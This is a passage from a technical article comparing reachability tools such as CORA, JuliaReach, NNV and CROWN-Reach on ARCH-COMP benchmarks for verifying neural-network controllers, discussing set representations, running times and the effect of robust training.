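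The initial set also leaves little room for overestimation. A spacecraft that starts at (70,70) with a speed of 0.28 along each axis has a total speed of 0.396, and the limit at that point is 0.403, so an enclosure that overestimates the speed there by 2% fails. JuliaReach can prove the specification if the range of initial speeds is halved, which lowers the highest initial speed to 0.198 and reduces the set to a quarter of its original volume. In 2023, JuliaReach's developers reported a proof only for a set about 60,000 times smaller than this one, so the tools have improved even though the official result has not changed.

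CartPole is difficult because its controller runs for 500 control cycles, one every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, which is ten times as many as for the quadrotor. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that this high frequency makes the enclosures looser. In the last two seconds, the cart's position, the pole's angle and its angular velocity must all lie within 0.001 of zero. CORA is the only tool that has proved this, and only with the initial radii cut to 40% of their original size. CROWN-Reach's results include an undecided instance called "Balancing", which is probably the same benchmark.

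### Star sets on the same benchmarks

NNV proved fewer specifications than the other three tools and usually needed more pieces. It did best on car following, TORA with the ReLU controller and the safe aircraft collision-avoidance instances, which it verified without any reported splitting. These all have ReLU controllers, for which stars can use the triangle relaxation, and their plants are linear or nearly so. TORA's only nonlinear term is 0.1 sin(x₃), and the only one in the car model is a small air-drag term.

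*ARCH-COMP23 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) lists NNV as the fastest tool on TORA with the ReLU controller, at 22 seconds, against 25 for CORA and 1,491 for JuliaReach. CORA has since reduced its time to 9 seconds. A convex set was clearly good enough for the proof, which agrees with Zhang and Xu's double-integrator example, where convex sets with linear constraints stayed fairly tight for a ReLU controller and a linear plant.

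The single pendulum also has a ReLU controller and only two state variables, but gravity adds a sine term to the plant. NNV split the initial set into 1,400 pieces, while CORA and CROWN-Reach did not need to split it. Some of this difference may come from passing sets back and forth between NNV and CORA, whose algorithms NNV uses for nonlinear plants, rather than from star sets.

### Standard and robust training

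The navigation benchmark has two controllers, which its designers created to test how training affects verification. Both controllers have the same plant, specification and initial set, and both are networks with two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons and a tanh output layer. The designers trained the first controller with ordinary reinforcement learning, which uses individual states. For the second, they represented the uncertainty about each state as a set and used the whole set to update the weights.

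CORA took 412 seconds on the standard controller, which required recursive splitting. It took 2.3 seconds on the robust controller without any splitting. CROWN-Reach was six times as fast on the robust controller as on the standard one and needed 25 pieces instead of 640. JuliaReach and NNV verified only the robust controller.

This effect is larger than most differences between tools. Apart from the quadrotor, CORA and CROWN-Reach differ by a factor of 10 or less on every benchmark that both verified. Training also changes which tool is faster here. CROWN-Reach is three times as fast as CORA on the standard controller, but CORA is ten times as fast on the robust one.

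The training method comes from the group that develops CORA, and it processes sets during training much as a verifier does later. This might explain why CORA gained the most, although all four tools benefited. The result also comes from a single pair of networks. Sasaki and colleagues do not compare how well the two controllers drive, so it is unclear from the benchmark whether the training that makes the robust one easier to verify also makes it move more slowly or less efficiently.

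### How far times move when the representation stays the same

Each tool in the next table kept its kind of set from year to year, yet its running time in seconds fell by a factor of 30 or more:

| Tool and benchmark | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA, quadrotor | 3,943 | 358 | 30 | 33 |
| JuliaReach, TORA with ReLU | about 2,040 | 1,491 | 232 | 66 |
| NNV, TORA with tanh | about 4,620 | 2,149 | 64 | absent |

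The 2022 times come from the teams' own computers, so hardware explains part of the first drop, and tuning explains part of the others. In 2022, CORA's developers chose in advance to use a quadratic approximation for the quadrotor controller's first activation layer and linear approximations for the rest. A year later, they used Ladner and Althoff's automatic refinement. JuliaReach's developers kept the same 240 boxes for TORA from 2022 onwards, but by 2025 they had switched to lower-order Taylor expansions.

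Running time also depends on how a tool is programmed. Between 2025 and 2026, JuliaReach's developers reorganised their Taylor model libraries. With the same boxes and settings, the new code was 3.5 times as fast on TORA and cut the proof for the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. CORA runs in MATLAB and JuliaReach in Julia, and Sasaki and colleagues warn readers to allow for the efficiency of each language. CROWN-Reach can use a graphics processor to bound the network, but the published description of the server does not list one.

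The tools' reported times don't all cover the same work. CORA's times include its initial random simulations, which took 5.7 of the 12.7 seconds on the unicycle in 2023. Small differences between tools therefore mean little, especially since the same tool's running time can change from year to year. CORA refuted the airplane specification in 2.7 seconds in 2025 and in 6.8 seconds in 2026, with no reported change of method.

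The 2022 report also lists separate times for CORA's specification checks, which rarely come near the worst case described by the hardness results for polynomial zonotopes. On the benchmarks that CORA verified, the final check took at most about 5% of the total time. For the quadrotor, it took 0.35 of 3,943 seconds. The specifications in these cases are mostly boxes or linear inequalities, and the sets were tight enough for a quick answer. Docking was the exception, with 5.3 seconds for the check and 4.2 for the reachable set.

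Comparing results across years can also mislead, because some benchmarks changed. In 2023, the single pendulum could start at any angle between 1 and 1.2, and all three tools showed that it was unsafe. The organisers later lowered the upper limit to 1.175, and the tools now prove that it is safe.

### Small networks and a missing experiment

The competition's controllers have at most 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers, 12 inputs and six outputs. According to Sasaki and colleagues, researchers can analyse much larger networks in isolation. The closed-loop results have levelled off. The tools that returned in 2025 verified only one more instance than the year before, and the verdicts barely changed in 2026. The organisers would like harder benchmarks with larger networks. Until those exist, the data cannot show whether polynomial zonotopes would keep their advantage on the quadrotor if its controller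 had thousands of neurons instead of 192.

None of these comparisons tests polynomial and constrained zonotopes on the same closed loop with everything else fixed. The competition tools differ in their sets, but also in their treatment of the plant, their splitting and their code. Zhang and Xu's closed-loop examples do not include polynomial zonotopes.

CORA's quadrotor proof is the closest thing to a controlled test. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues also report that CORA could complete the proof only after refining its linear approximations. This is good evidence that curvature in the network's approximation can determine whether a proof succeeds. But CORA used polynomial zonotopes with and without refinement, so the test does not compare them with another kind of set. Ladner and Althoff's test of exponent relaxation on a digit classifier compares a zonotope with a polynomial zonotope, but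 it has no plant or control cycles.

No experiment could change only the type of set, because polynomial and constrained zonotopes each come with their own way of approximating a neuron. An experimenter could still fix the plant, the controller, the initial set, the programming language and the time limit, and measure the size of both enclosures after every control cycle.
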